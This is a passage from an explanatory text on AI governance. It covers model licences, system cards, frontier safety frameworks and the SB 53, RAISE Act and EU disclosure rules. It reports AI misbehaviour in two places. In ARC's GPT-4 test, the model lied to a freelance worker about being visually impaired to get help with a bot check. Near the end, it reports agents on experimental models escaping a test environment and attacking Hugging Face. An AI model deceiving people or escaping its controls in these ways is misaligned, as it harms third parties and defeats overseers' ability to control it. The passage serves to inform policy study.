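Researchers without an invitation gain little from these arrangements. OpenAI's usage policy, in force since 20 November 2026, lets customers evaluate and benchmark its models but forbids "unsolicited safety testing". On a plain reading, a graduate student may measure how well a model solves equations but needs OpenAI's permission to test whether it would help someone build a weapon.

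## Licences on model weights

OpenAI can enforce its usage policy because every request to its models reaches its own computers. A developer who publishes weights gives up that control and has to rely mainly on a licence, which is permission with conditions. Where copyright protects a work, people need the owner's permission to copy it, so the owner can give permission only to those who accept its rules. A use-restricted licence lets people copy and change a model but forbids certain uses.

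OpenAI could ask its four GPT-2 partners to sign an agreement. The developer of a popular open-weight model can't do this with every user, because it has no contact with most of them, and some get a modified version of the model from someone else under another name.

### How the rules follow the model

The RAIL Initiative, which promotes "responsible AI licences" (RAILs), helped to write the licence for BLOOM, the BigScience project's language model, according to the group's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*. The licence (BigScience, 2022) allows anyone to copy, change and share BLOOM free of charge, and to make money from it. An attachment lists 13 forbidden uses.

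Anyone who shares the model or a modified version must give each recipient a copy of the licence. They must also include the same bans as "an enforceable provision" in any agreement covering their version, and require their users to comply.

The RAIL Initiative gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a model to run a commercial chatbot. The company may sell the chatbot on its own terms, but those terms must include the bans in the original model's licence. A customer who adapts the chatbot and passes it on must include them too. RAILs pass on these bans by a method similar to copyleft, which open-source programmers have long used to keep improved versions of a free program free.

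BigScience's licence for BLOOM also closes two loopholes. It defines distribution to include offering the model over the internet without handing over the weights, and derivatives to include new models trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly.

Some of the 13 bans cover conduct that is usually illegal anyway, such as exploiting children. Others go further and forbid using BLOOM to give medical advice, to predict whether a person will commit a crime, or to publish text without making clear that a machine wrote it. A researcher who worked on hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text soon objected to the last of these in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion thread that yjernite had opened for BigScience. He pointed out that the ban affected his entire field, since a label would defeat the purpose of hiding the message.

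Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions, came out in August 2022 under CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), a close copy of the BLOOM licence. The licence forbids 11 uses. CompVis, a German university group that helped to develop the model, dropped BLOOM's ban on unlabelled text, which had little relevance to images. It also dropped the ban on impersonating people, although that ban was very relevant to images. A fake photograph of a real person can still break the licence if it is defamatory or if somebody uses false information to cause harm, but impersonation alone does not. Stability AI (2023), the company that promoted Stable Diffusion, described the terms to the US Congress as an "ethical use license".

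### The LLaMA leak and what Meta did next

Meta tried a stricter approach in February 2023 with LLaMA, a set of four language models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. Its licence allowed only non-commercial research. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and people could then get the models without Meta's approval. Meta sent copyright complaints about some copies and download tools, but it could not recall the files.

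The scheme depended on every approved applicant keeping the file private, so each approval increased the risk of a leak. The licence was more effective than the application form. When a Stanford team fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca that March, the team forbade commercial use, citing LLaMA's licence as one reason. The team behind Vicuna, another chatbot, at first published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, so that users had to obtain the original separately. Both teams worked in public and had reputations to protect, unlike anonymous users of the leaked copy.

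In July 2023 Meta made the next version, Llama 2, available to nearly everyone, including businesses. Users accept the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) by clicking a button or by using the model.

| | BLOOM and Stable Diffusion | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Anyone | Anyone, but the largest companies need Meta's permission |
| Forbidden uses | A list in the licence (13 and 11 items) | A separate acceptable use policy, which the licence makes binding |
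| What people who share the model must pass on | A copy of the licence, and the bans as an enforceable term | A copy of the licence |
| Training other language models | Allowed, but close imitations inherit the bans | Forbidden, except for Llama 2 and models derived from it |
| Ending the permission | The copyright grant is irrevocable, subject to the conditions | Meta may end it after a breach, and the user must then delete the model |

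The "largest companies" are those whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023, the calendar month before Llama 2 came out. A company that had 800 million users that month needs permission, which Meta can refuse for any reason, but a start-up that reached 800 million two years later does not, though it would have to check again for each new version of Llama. Fortune (2023) found the clause ironic given Meta's talk of open source.

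The 700-million-user threshold stops Meta's few largest competitors from using Llama for free. It does nothing to prevent misuse, since a company with 10 million users can do as much harm per user as one with 800 million. The ban on using Llama to improve other language models was also aimed at competitors. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) no longer had this ban and instead requires anyone who distributes a model improved with Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* kept the threshold. Meta thus used the same licence to restrain both harmful uses and rivals, which later mattered in Europe.

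### How common the licences are

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted licences on Hugging Face. RAILs covered 1% of licensed models in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24.0% (41,700 of 174,163) in January 2024. Image generators were the largest group of RAIL-licensed models, because people who adapted Stable Diffusion had to keep its terms. RAILs ranked fourth by downloads, so the most popular models more often had other licences.

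A year later, several of the same researchers reported a figure of 12.1% in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2025). They analysed 1.7 million models, but only about 650,000 had any licence. The 12.1% must refer to the licensed models, because the same count puts open-source licences at 61.5%, and 61.5% of 1.7 million would be more than a million models, well over the number licensed.

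The two studies therefore use the same kind of denominator, and a rough comparison is fair after one correction. The 2025 study treats Llama's terms and similar licences as RAILs, while the 2024 study counted Llama 2's 3,566 models separately. Adding them raises the 2024 share to 26%. On that basis, the share of licensed models with use restrictions fell by more than half, while their number grew from about 45,000 to about 79,000. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing, which is true only of the number. (They also cite the 308 licences that people made with their free online tool in 14 months, a tiny figure beside 79,000.)

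The size of the fall is uncertain because researchers sort licences differently. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found licences written for machine learning on 19.0% of 605,367 licensed models in April 2025, and could not classify the licences of another 13.5%. Even 19% is below the corresponding share in early 2024, which was about a quarter.

Use restrictions remain fairly common among the most downloaded models. Chae and colleagues found that 21.2% of the 500 they studied had an acceptable use policy in January 2026, while 61.4% had a permissive open-source licence. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets people use the work for any purpose as long as they keep certain notices with it.

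### Where the terms get lost

A duty to pass on the bans works only if everyone in the chain fulfils it. Jewitt and colleagues tested whether people do this by searching GitHub for programs that load popular models from Hugging Face. They checked that each program ran the model instead of just mentioning it, then compared the model's licence with the licences in the program's repository. Among repositories that used a model with a machine learning licence, 0.4% had a licence of the same kind, and most of the others had a permissive one.

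Jewitt and colleagues concluded that only 0.4% of the repositories complied with the restrictive model licences they relied on. This probably overstates the number of breaches, because a program can name a model and leave each user to download it from Hugging Face, where the original licence still applies. The programmer has then shared code but not the model, and the BLOOM licence explicitly exempts accompanying code from its bans. The figure also comes from licence files, so it does not measure how many people used a model for a forbidden purpose.

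The measured rate of licence conflicts also depends on the rules used to identify them. Jewitt and colleagues found a conflict in 35.5% of all links between a model and a repository, compared with 1.1% and 3.2% under two older sets of rules. Researchers using the older rules miss real conflicts because those rules take little account of bans on particular uses, but the large gap shows that the result depends heavily on what a researcher counts as passing on the terms.

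Fine-tuned models are better evidence, because they are clearly derivatives and so the duty applies to them. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared 320,065 fine-tuned models with the models they came from and found that the licence had changed in 15% of cases. Some of those changes were legitimate, for instance from one permissive licence to another. But the changes tended to replace the terms of Llama, Stable Diffusion and Google's Gemma models with permissive licences. Gemma's licence, which also requires people to pass on its terms, was most often replaced by Apache 2.0 or MIT. Somebody who downloads such a version has no reason to suspect that the original licence bans some uses.

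Carelessness explains much of this, because developers also neglect permissive licences, which require people to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that 95.8% of models with a permissive label lacked the full licence text. Even when a model came with the right documents, only 5.75% of the programs that used it preserved the notice. Many developers evidently treat a licence as a label on a web page. This neglect does more damage to use-restricted licences, which lose their purpose without the list of bans, while a missing notice usually only deprives somebody of credit.

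### Whether a developer could enforce the bans

To enforce a ban in court, a developer has to show three things, each of them difficult: that it has a right to enforce, that the ban binds the user, and that the user broke the ban.

A licensor's right to enforce a licence is strongest if copyright protects the weights. Somebody who copies a protected work outside the terms of its licence infringes copyright, even if they never agreed to those terms. In 2008 a US appeals court accepted, in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, that the conditions of an open-source licence could be enforceable through copyright. But that case concerned code written by people, whereas an automated training process sets a model's weights, and US copyright requires a human author. Chae and colleagues think copyright in weights is unlikely, though no court has settled the question.

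If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the licence is at most a contract. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that contract claims may fail too. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, so a court may refuse to enforce a contract that restricts copying of something Congress left unprotected. They consider bans on building competing models even weaker than bans on harmful uses. When they wrote the paper, no AI developer had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of such terms. Developers had only suspended accounts, which they can't do when the user has the weights.

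A contract also binds only people who have agreed to it. Meta asks users of Llama to click "I Accept", which is fairly good evidence of agreement, but someone who downloads a renamed copy from another site may never see the terms. US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to unless the user had adequate notice of them, as in a 2014 case against the bookseller Barnes & Noble. Chae and colleagues note that many model cards do not mention a use policy.

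Even with a perfect contract, the developer would still need a way to detect breaches. OpenAI could find spammers among GPT-3's users by reading their requests, but BigScience cannot see the requests of a spammer who runs BLOOM on a rented computer. McDuff and colleagues suggest that hidden marks in a model's weights or output might one day help trace it, though they consider current tools for detecting breaches severely lacking.

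It is also unclear who could sue. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) imagined that BigScience releases a model under the licence, another company improves it, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass him online. The licence requires the company to make the ban on harassment enforceable, but not to enforce it. Mitchell could not tell whether he, BigScience or only the company could sue the harasser, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing. He suggested that a stronger licence would require companies to act on violations and report them to the original developer, and would give victims a right to sue.

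### The case for writing the bans anyway

Defenders of use restrictions do not expect many lawsuits. The RAIL Initiative advises developers who discover a breach to contact the user first, since the breach may be a mistake. If that fails, they can ask the site hosting the model to remove it, and go to court only as a last resort. A site like Hugging Face can act within days, without a judge deciding whether weights have an author under copyright law. Removal works only against people who publish their versions, but they are also the ones who could spread an unlabelled copy most widely.

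Despite his criticism, Mitchell thought a credible legal threat could deter people surprisingly well. It works on those who read licences and have something to lose, which includes companies that want to sell software for predicting crime or judging asylum claims, but not fraudsters. Such companies have lawyers, assets and customers who ask about licences. The bans are therefore more useful against questionable products than against crime, although developers usually justify them by pointing to criminals.

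Chae and colleagues add that a use policy can shape what a community expects even where no court would enforce it. They suggest strengthening it by requiring people to acknowledge the restrictions before downloading and by letting users report violations. These are reasonable ideas, but nobody has yet measured whether a use-restricted licence reduces misuse.

Some developers see publishing nothing as the alternative to a licence that bans certain uses. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four people who had chosen such licences for prominent projects, and found that they wanted to share their work but worried about how others would use it. If a cautious developer releases a model only because such a licence is available, the licence has increased access even if its bans are weak. For a dangerous model, this is an argument against the licence, because it would give the developer false reassurance.

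### Permissive licences and the definition of open source

Other developers dropped use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek put them in the licence for its V3 model in December 2024, but released its reasoning model R1 a month later under the MIT licence. Alibaba uses Apache 2.0 for most of its Qwen models, which made up almost a fifth of the 500 popular models in January 2026. OpenAI chose the same licence in August 2025 for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it had announced earlier that year.

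In August 2026 Meta joined them by releasing Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for use on people's own computers, under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change from the "janky Llama licenses of old" in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026).

Permissive licences are more practical than the alternatives, partly because company lawyers already know MIT and Apache 2.0 but have to read each new use-restricted licence afresh. One person interviewed by McDuff and colleagues said users find it hard to tell one custom licence from another. Restrictions also limit what others can build. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, switched its Dolma training dataset from a use-restricted licence to a permissive one, which allowed it to release the OLMo models trained on that data under Apache 2.0.

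Some companies use permissive licences but still try to set conditions. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but Chae and colleagues found no reference to it in the model cards or licences. Apache 2.0 gives users broad rights without restricting the purpose of use, so a ban published elsewhere probably has no legal force. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released its Kimi K2 model in 2025 under a modified MIT licence. The licence requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Like Meta's licence, it sets a user threshold, but companies above the threshold can still use the model if they credit it.

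The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, rejects use restrictions. Under its definition, a licence may not discriminate against any field of activity, so it cannot forbid military or commercial use. The RAIL Initiative accepts that its licences are therefore not open source, though it calls them "open".

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate Open Source AI Definition. McDuff and colleagues describe the work on it as partly a response to the spread of use restrictions. Under the definition, people must be free to use an AI system for any purpose, study it, change it and share it. The developer must release the weights, the code for training and running the system, and detailed information about the training data, so that people can study and change the system. The data can stay private if the developer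 cannot lawfully share them, for example because they contain medical records.

Llama and BLOOM fail this test because of their licence restrictions. DeepSeek's R1 and gpt-oss have suitable licences, but their developers did not release all the training code and data information, so the models are only open-weight. Very few models meet the full definition, but it has made it harder for companies to call their models "open source", and those that use the term loosely can expect public criticism.

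Permissive licences rely on the law and the model's own limits to prevent misuse. A developer can try to make a model less dangerous before releasing it, as OpenAI did when it filtered some material on biological and other weapons out of gpt-oss's training data. This has an advantage over a licence because it affects even people who never read the terms. Someone with the weights can still fine-tune the model on the missing material, but that is harder than ignoring a licence because it takes skill, data and computing power.

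### Which licences earn the European exemption

Under the EU's AI Act, a model's licence helps decide whether its developer qualifies for the open-source exemption from documentation duties. To qualify, the developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. An exempt developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

The Act does not list acceptable licences, so the European Commission explained how it interprets the requirement in guidelines in July 2025. A licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must not charge for it. The licence may require users to credit the original developer and to distribute later versions under the same or similar terms. The Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, restrict companies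 above a certain number of users, or demand a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences clearly qualify for the exemption. The original LLaMA licence does not, because it was for research only, and neither do the later Llama licences, because of their threshold of 700 million monthly active users. The test concerns the rights a licence grants to everyone, so Meta cannot rely on the exemption for those models, even though a European start-up would be far below the threshold.

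BLOOM's licence is a harder case. It has no commercial limits, and its duty to pass on the terms resembles copyleft, which the Commission accepts, but its bans restrict use. The guidelines leave some room for proportionate terms aimed at serious risks to safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on exploiting children would probably qualify. Bans on all medical advice, or on any text without a label, are much broader, and a regulator could easily find them disproportionate. The guidelines do not bind courts, and no court has ruled on such a licence.

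The Commission thus came closer to the Open Source Initiative than to the RAIL Initiative, although it adopted neither group's definition. It does not require training code or detailed information about the data, so an open-weight model can qualify for the exemption. But a developer that copies a community licence with many bans meant to prevent harm risks losing the exemption, which it would get by choosing the MIT licence. Other public bodies have taken the opposite approach. PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, prefers open models whose licences rule out unethical uses, and California's AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to attach responsible-use terms when they license their models.

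The exemption matters most to developers of small and medium-sized models, because it does not cover models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

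## GPT-4 and the disclosure of dangerous capabilities

A use-restricted licence lists what people must not do with a model but doesn't show whether the model can do those things well. Developers came to report such capabilities separately, in documents they published at launch. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3, with a system card, a report of about 60 pages on its safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI had also published a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 a year earlier, but it had much more to report about GPT-4.

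### What the testers found

OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, to try to get harmful responses out of GPT-4, a practice called red teaming. They worked largely with early versions that had few safeguards. The GPT-4 System Card included some of their requests, along with an early version's compliant answer and the launch version's refusal.

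The testers found that the early model could retrieve public but hard-to-find information about weapons and explain it to someone without scientific training. They did not think access to GPT-4 was enough to build a weapon. The model could also help with hacking by drafting phishing messages and explaining some software flaws, but its tendency to make things up limited its use.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself without human help, and in a preliminary assessment found it ineffective at doing so. In one exercise, the model messaged a freelance worker for help with a test meant to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a visual impairment. This became the best-known passage in the system card, but it made the model seem more independent than it was,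 because an ARC researcher had operated the web browser for it. ARC also did not have access to the final version of the model and could not fine-tune it. ARC's evaluation team later became METR, one of the four assessors OpenAI named in November 2026.

The evidence in the GPT-4 system card was thin by later standards. The card contained examples and expert opinions about weapons, but no measurement of how much further an amateur would get with GPT-4 than with a search engine.

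### What OpenAI kept back

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training method, training compute or dataset construction. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" but did not say which omissions each reason explained. It planned to give more details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

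Disclosing how many parameters GPT-4 has might help a rival laboratory build a similar model sooner, which OpenAI could call a safety concern as well as a commercial one, but it would not help anyone make a weapon. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more pressing reason for withholding such details at that point, though he expected safety to become more important.

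When OpenAI released GPT-4, it discussed the model's dangers at length but said almost nothing about how it had built the model. Researchers in 2018 had done the opposite, explaining how they built their models and rarely discussing the dangers.

### Warning people without instructing them

If a model can help an amateur with a step that used to need an expert, health officials, laboratory suppliers and other developers have reason to know, but so does anyone looking for that help. A vague warning is of little use to either group. More detail helps outside scientists check the claim, but the questions and the model's successful answers, which they would most like to see, are also the most useful material for someone who wants to misuse the model.

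Developers mostly report dangerous capabilities by publishing a score and a general description of the task while keeping the questions and answers private. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI illustrated one chemical risk with a leukaemia drug instead of a dangerous compound, so readers could see what kind of help the model gave without getting that help themselves. Developers can also share the full results with a government institute or with testers who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

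How much a warning helps people misuse a model depends on how the developer has released it. If the model is behind an API, the developer can block the dangerous answers before describing them. If the weights are open, the developer cannot block answers from copies people already have, so a detailed report could direct them to a dangerous ability in those copies.

When a company publishes its findings but withholds the underlying material, outsiders have to trust the company's grading. A company can also use "too dangerous to publish" as an excuse for leaving out an embarrassing result, and readers can't tell whether the danger is the real reason.

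### From describing risks to setting thresholds

A company could publish a frightening system card and release the model anyway, because nothing in the card committed it to a decision. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) proposed connecting a card's findings to the decision to release. Shevlane, by then at Google DeepMind, was its first author, and his co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC.

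"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" distinguished two kinds of test. A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether a model could do serious harm, for example by hacking or manipulating people. An alignment evaluation measures whether it is inclined to use such abilities harmfully. Developers would use the results to decide whether to continue training, whether and how to release the model, how well to guard the weights and what to tell outsiders. The risks in question were on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

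Three companies wrote policies that are now usually called frontier safety frameworks. In each one, the company names abilities that would be dangerous, sets a threshold for them and describes what it will do when a model reaches that threshold.

| Company and policy | First version | How it graded models | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | AI Safety Levels (ASL), modelled on the levels for biology laboratories | Pause training or release if the safeguards for a level are not ready |
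| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Low, medium, high or critical risk in four categories | Release only models rated medium or lower once safeguards are in place |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Critical capability levels in several fields | Apply stronger security or limits on use, and possibly put release on hold |

The thresholds made it possible to accuse a company of breaking its own rule, which nobody could have done to OpenAI over GPT-2 or GPT-3. But each company wrote the rule, ran the tests and judged the results itself.

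### Claude Opus 4, from test to published report

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to a released model for the first time. A model reached the relevant threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

In one test, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without its usual safeguards. Graders then scored the plans.

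| Help available | Average score | Compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% (±13) | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% (±11) | 1.7 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% (±13) | 2.5 times |

The groups were small, so the margins of error are wide, and those for the two models overlap slightly, at 50 to 53%. Making a weapon also takes much more than a good written plan, so the trial measures only one stage of a longer process. Anthropic considered the results alongside other tests and expert judgment.

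Anthropic applied the higher protections to Opus 4 without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explained that the company's policy required them if a model had reached the threshold or if Anthropic had "not yet determined" that it was sufficiently far below. Opus 4 fell under the second condition. The rule requires evidence that a model is safe enough for lower protections, so an uncertain result leads to more protection. On the same day, Anthropic released the weaker Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, the level it had used for all its earlier models.

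Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and guarded the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. Separate programs called classifiers screened users' requests and the model's answers in real time, and blocked those that would help with certain weapons. This guarded against users who had found wording that got past the model's own training. It also blocked some legitimate scientists, so Anthropic allowed exemptions for vetted users.

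To protect the weights, Anthropic required two people to approve certain kinds of access and limited how fast data could leave its systems. The speed limit works because weight files are so large. At 10 megabytes a second, for instance, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy a one-terabyte model, and somebody might notice in that time.

Anthropic published the trial results in a system card and described the safeguards in a separate report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It had prepared the safeguards before it had a model that needed them because it expected one soon. Outsiders could follow the reasoning from test to safeguard, which had not been possible with GPT-4, but they could not repeat the trial or check the graders' marks.

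### Commitments that companies changed

Eight days before that release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post from the day of the release, pointed out another change. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, before it trained a model that reached ASL-3. A later version of the policy omitted this promise.

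Both changes can be defended, since few companies could stop a skilled employee who secretly works for a foreign government, and it is hard to write good rules for a model two levels ahead. But a threshold system is supposed to bind a company when keeping the promise becomes inconvenient, and that is when Anthropic changed the security standard.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework and stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, leaving political manipulation to its usage rules. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly and judged that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025.

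Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the commitment to hold back models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The company also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular risk reports. It argued that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead, which is also the reasoning behind OpenAI's clause about rivals. The argument is serious, but it applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the original commitment.

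### Late and missing cards

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, available on 25 March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental, although many people were already using the model. Critics found the card sparse, especially on dangerous capabilities. In a later open letter, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a pledge it had made to governments at a summit in Seoul.

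In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers without a system card. A spokesperson said there would be no separate card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". This explanation is somewhat plausible, since OpenAI had more capable models at the time. But a cheaper model may reach far more users than the most capable one, and the company alone decided which models counted as frontier. A month later, OpenAI launched a web page with some safety test results for its models, including GPT-4.1.

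Grok 4 was the clearest breach. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released it on 9 July 2025 without a safety report and called it the most intelligent model in the world. Researchers at rival laboratories objected publicly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless, though both conceded that their own employers' record was imperfect. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

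In all three cases customers could use a powerful model before they could read about its risks, or without ever getting a full report. None of the companies seems to have suffered much as a result, yet Google and OpenAI felt obliged to give reasons, and xAI eventually produced a system card. Hardly anybody would have asked for one in early 2023, but by 2025 publishing a card had become a norm, and a company that broke it was expected to explain why.

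### How open the companies are

Two independent indexes give companies generally low scores for disclosure. In the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, companies averaged about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Some of the drop comes from changed questions and the addition of low-scoring companies, so it overstates how much individual companies reduced their disclosure. Training data, training computation and the effects of models after release were among the weakest areas.

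IBM's result also indicates that a company can do well on this index without having anything useful to report about dangerous capabilities. IBM does not make the most capable models, so it has less to disclose about weapons, and it earned its score by documenting things such as its data.

In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, got grades in the D range. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and the grades depend on the reviewers' judgment, but the ranking matches the public record in one respect: the companies that wrote the first safety frameworks still report the most.

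### The laws of California, New York and the EU

California was the first US state to make these practices compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's version is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which legislators rewrote to follow California's wording closely. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reports.

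The EU's counterpart is the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice. Most leading American developers signed the whole Code. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the AI Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
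| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same thresholds | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations), whatever their revenue |
| Safety framework | Publish it, review it yearly and justify material changes within 30 days | The same, but the company must describe its methods "in detail" | Send it to the AI Office; publish a summary where this helps to reduce risk |
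| Report on each new model | Publish it by the day of release | The same | Send it to the AI Office by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases; publish a summary on the same condition |
| Risks from the company's own use | Confidential summary to the state every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | No separate filing |
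| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside testing | Disclose how far outsiders were involved | The same | Required, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

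The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, and its penalties are far higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. In California, it would have to commit 600 separate violations to face a similar fine in dollars. However, the American laws make more information public. Developers in California publish their frameworks on their websites, whereas in the EU the fullest version goes to officials.

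SB 53 would have changed at least one of the 2025 cases. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer "deploys" a model as soon as outsiders can use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google would have had to argue that this exception covered an experimental model with a mass audience. Whether GPT-4.1 counted as a frontier model would have depended on the amount of computing power used, which is not public, rather than on OpenAI's opinion. If Grok 4 was above the computing threshold, as outside estimates suggest, xAI could not have waited six weeks.

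### Company habits turned into duties

Legislators openly borrowed the idea from industry. Both American laws state that the major developers had already established safety frameworks "as an industry best practice", and that not every company reported enough. The topics that a framework must cover are much like those in the existing ones: thresholds, safeguards, security for the weights, outside assessment and a review before release. A developer can meet the reporting duty by putting the required information in "a system card or model card", two formats that researchers and companies had invented for themselves.

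Several duties are new. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. It must report certain incidents to the state and summarise the risks of models it uses internally. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full text for five years. In New York it must also register, disclose its main owners and contribute to the cost of supervision.

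Neither state tells a company where to put its thresholds. A company may say that it will act only when a model can do nearly all the work of building a weapon, and it complies if it keeps that promise. It may also weaken its framework, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, as long as it publishes a justification. Detailed promises now carry legal risk, which gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones. New York partly protects against this by requiring detail. A bill by New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes, *An Act to amend the general business law*, would go further and have the state set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028.

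In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the design of California's SB 53 as a way to learn. Regulating too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies choose their methods but requires them to disclose the evidence, so that lawmakers can write better laws later. However, much of that evidence stays confidential. Reports of incidents and internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, and the public gets only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

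SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Its scale of harm is much smaller than the one in "Model evaluation for extreme risks", but a catastrophic risk still means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

### The first tests of the new rules

The earliest prominent accusation under SB 53 depended on how to interpret a sentence in OpenAI's own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the accusation in February 2026, after OpenAI had rated its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group argued that the framework required further safeguards against misbehavior by a model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

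A far more serious case followed in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face.

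Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Under the law's definitions, losing control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if somebody dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but hacking one company's systems falls well short of the threshold of a billion dollars in damage or 50 casualties. The only other category that might apply is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, and that counts only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore lose control of hundreds of agents for days without having to report it.

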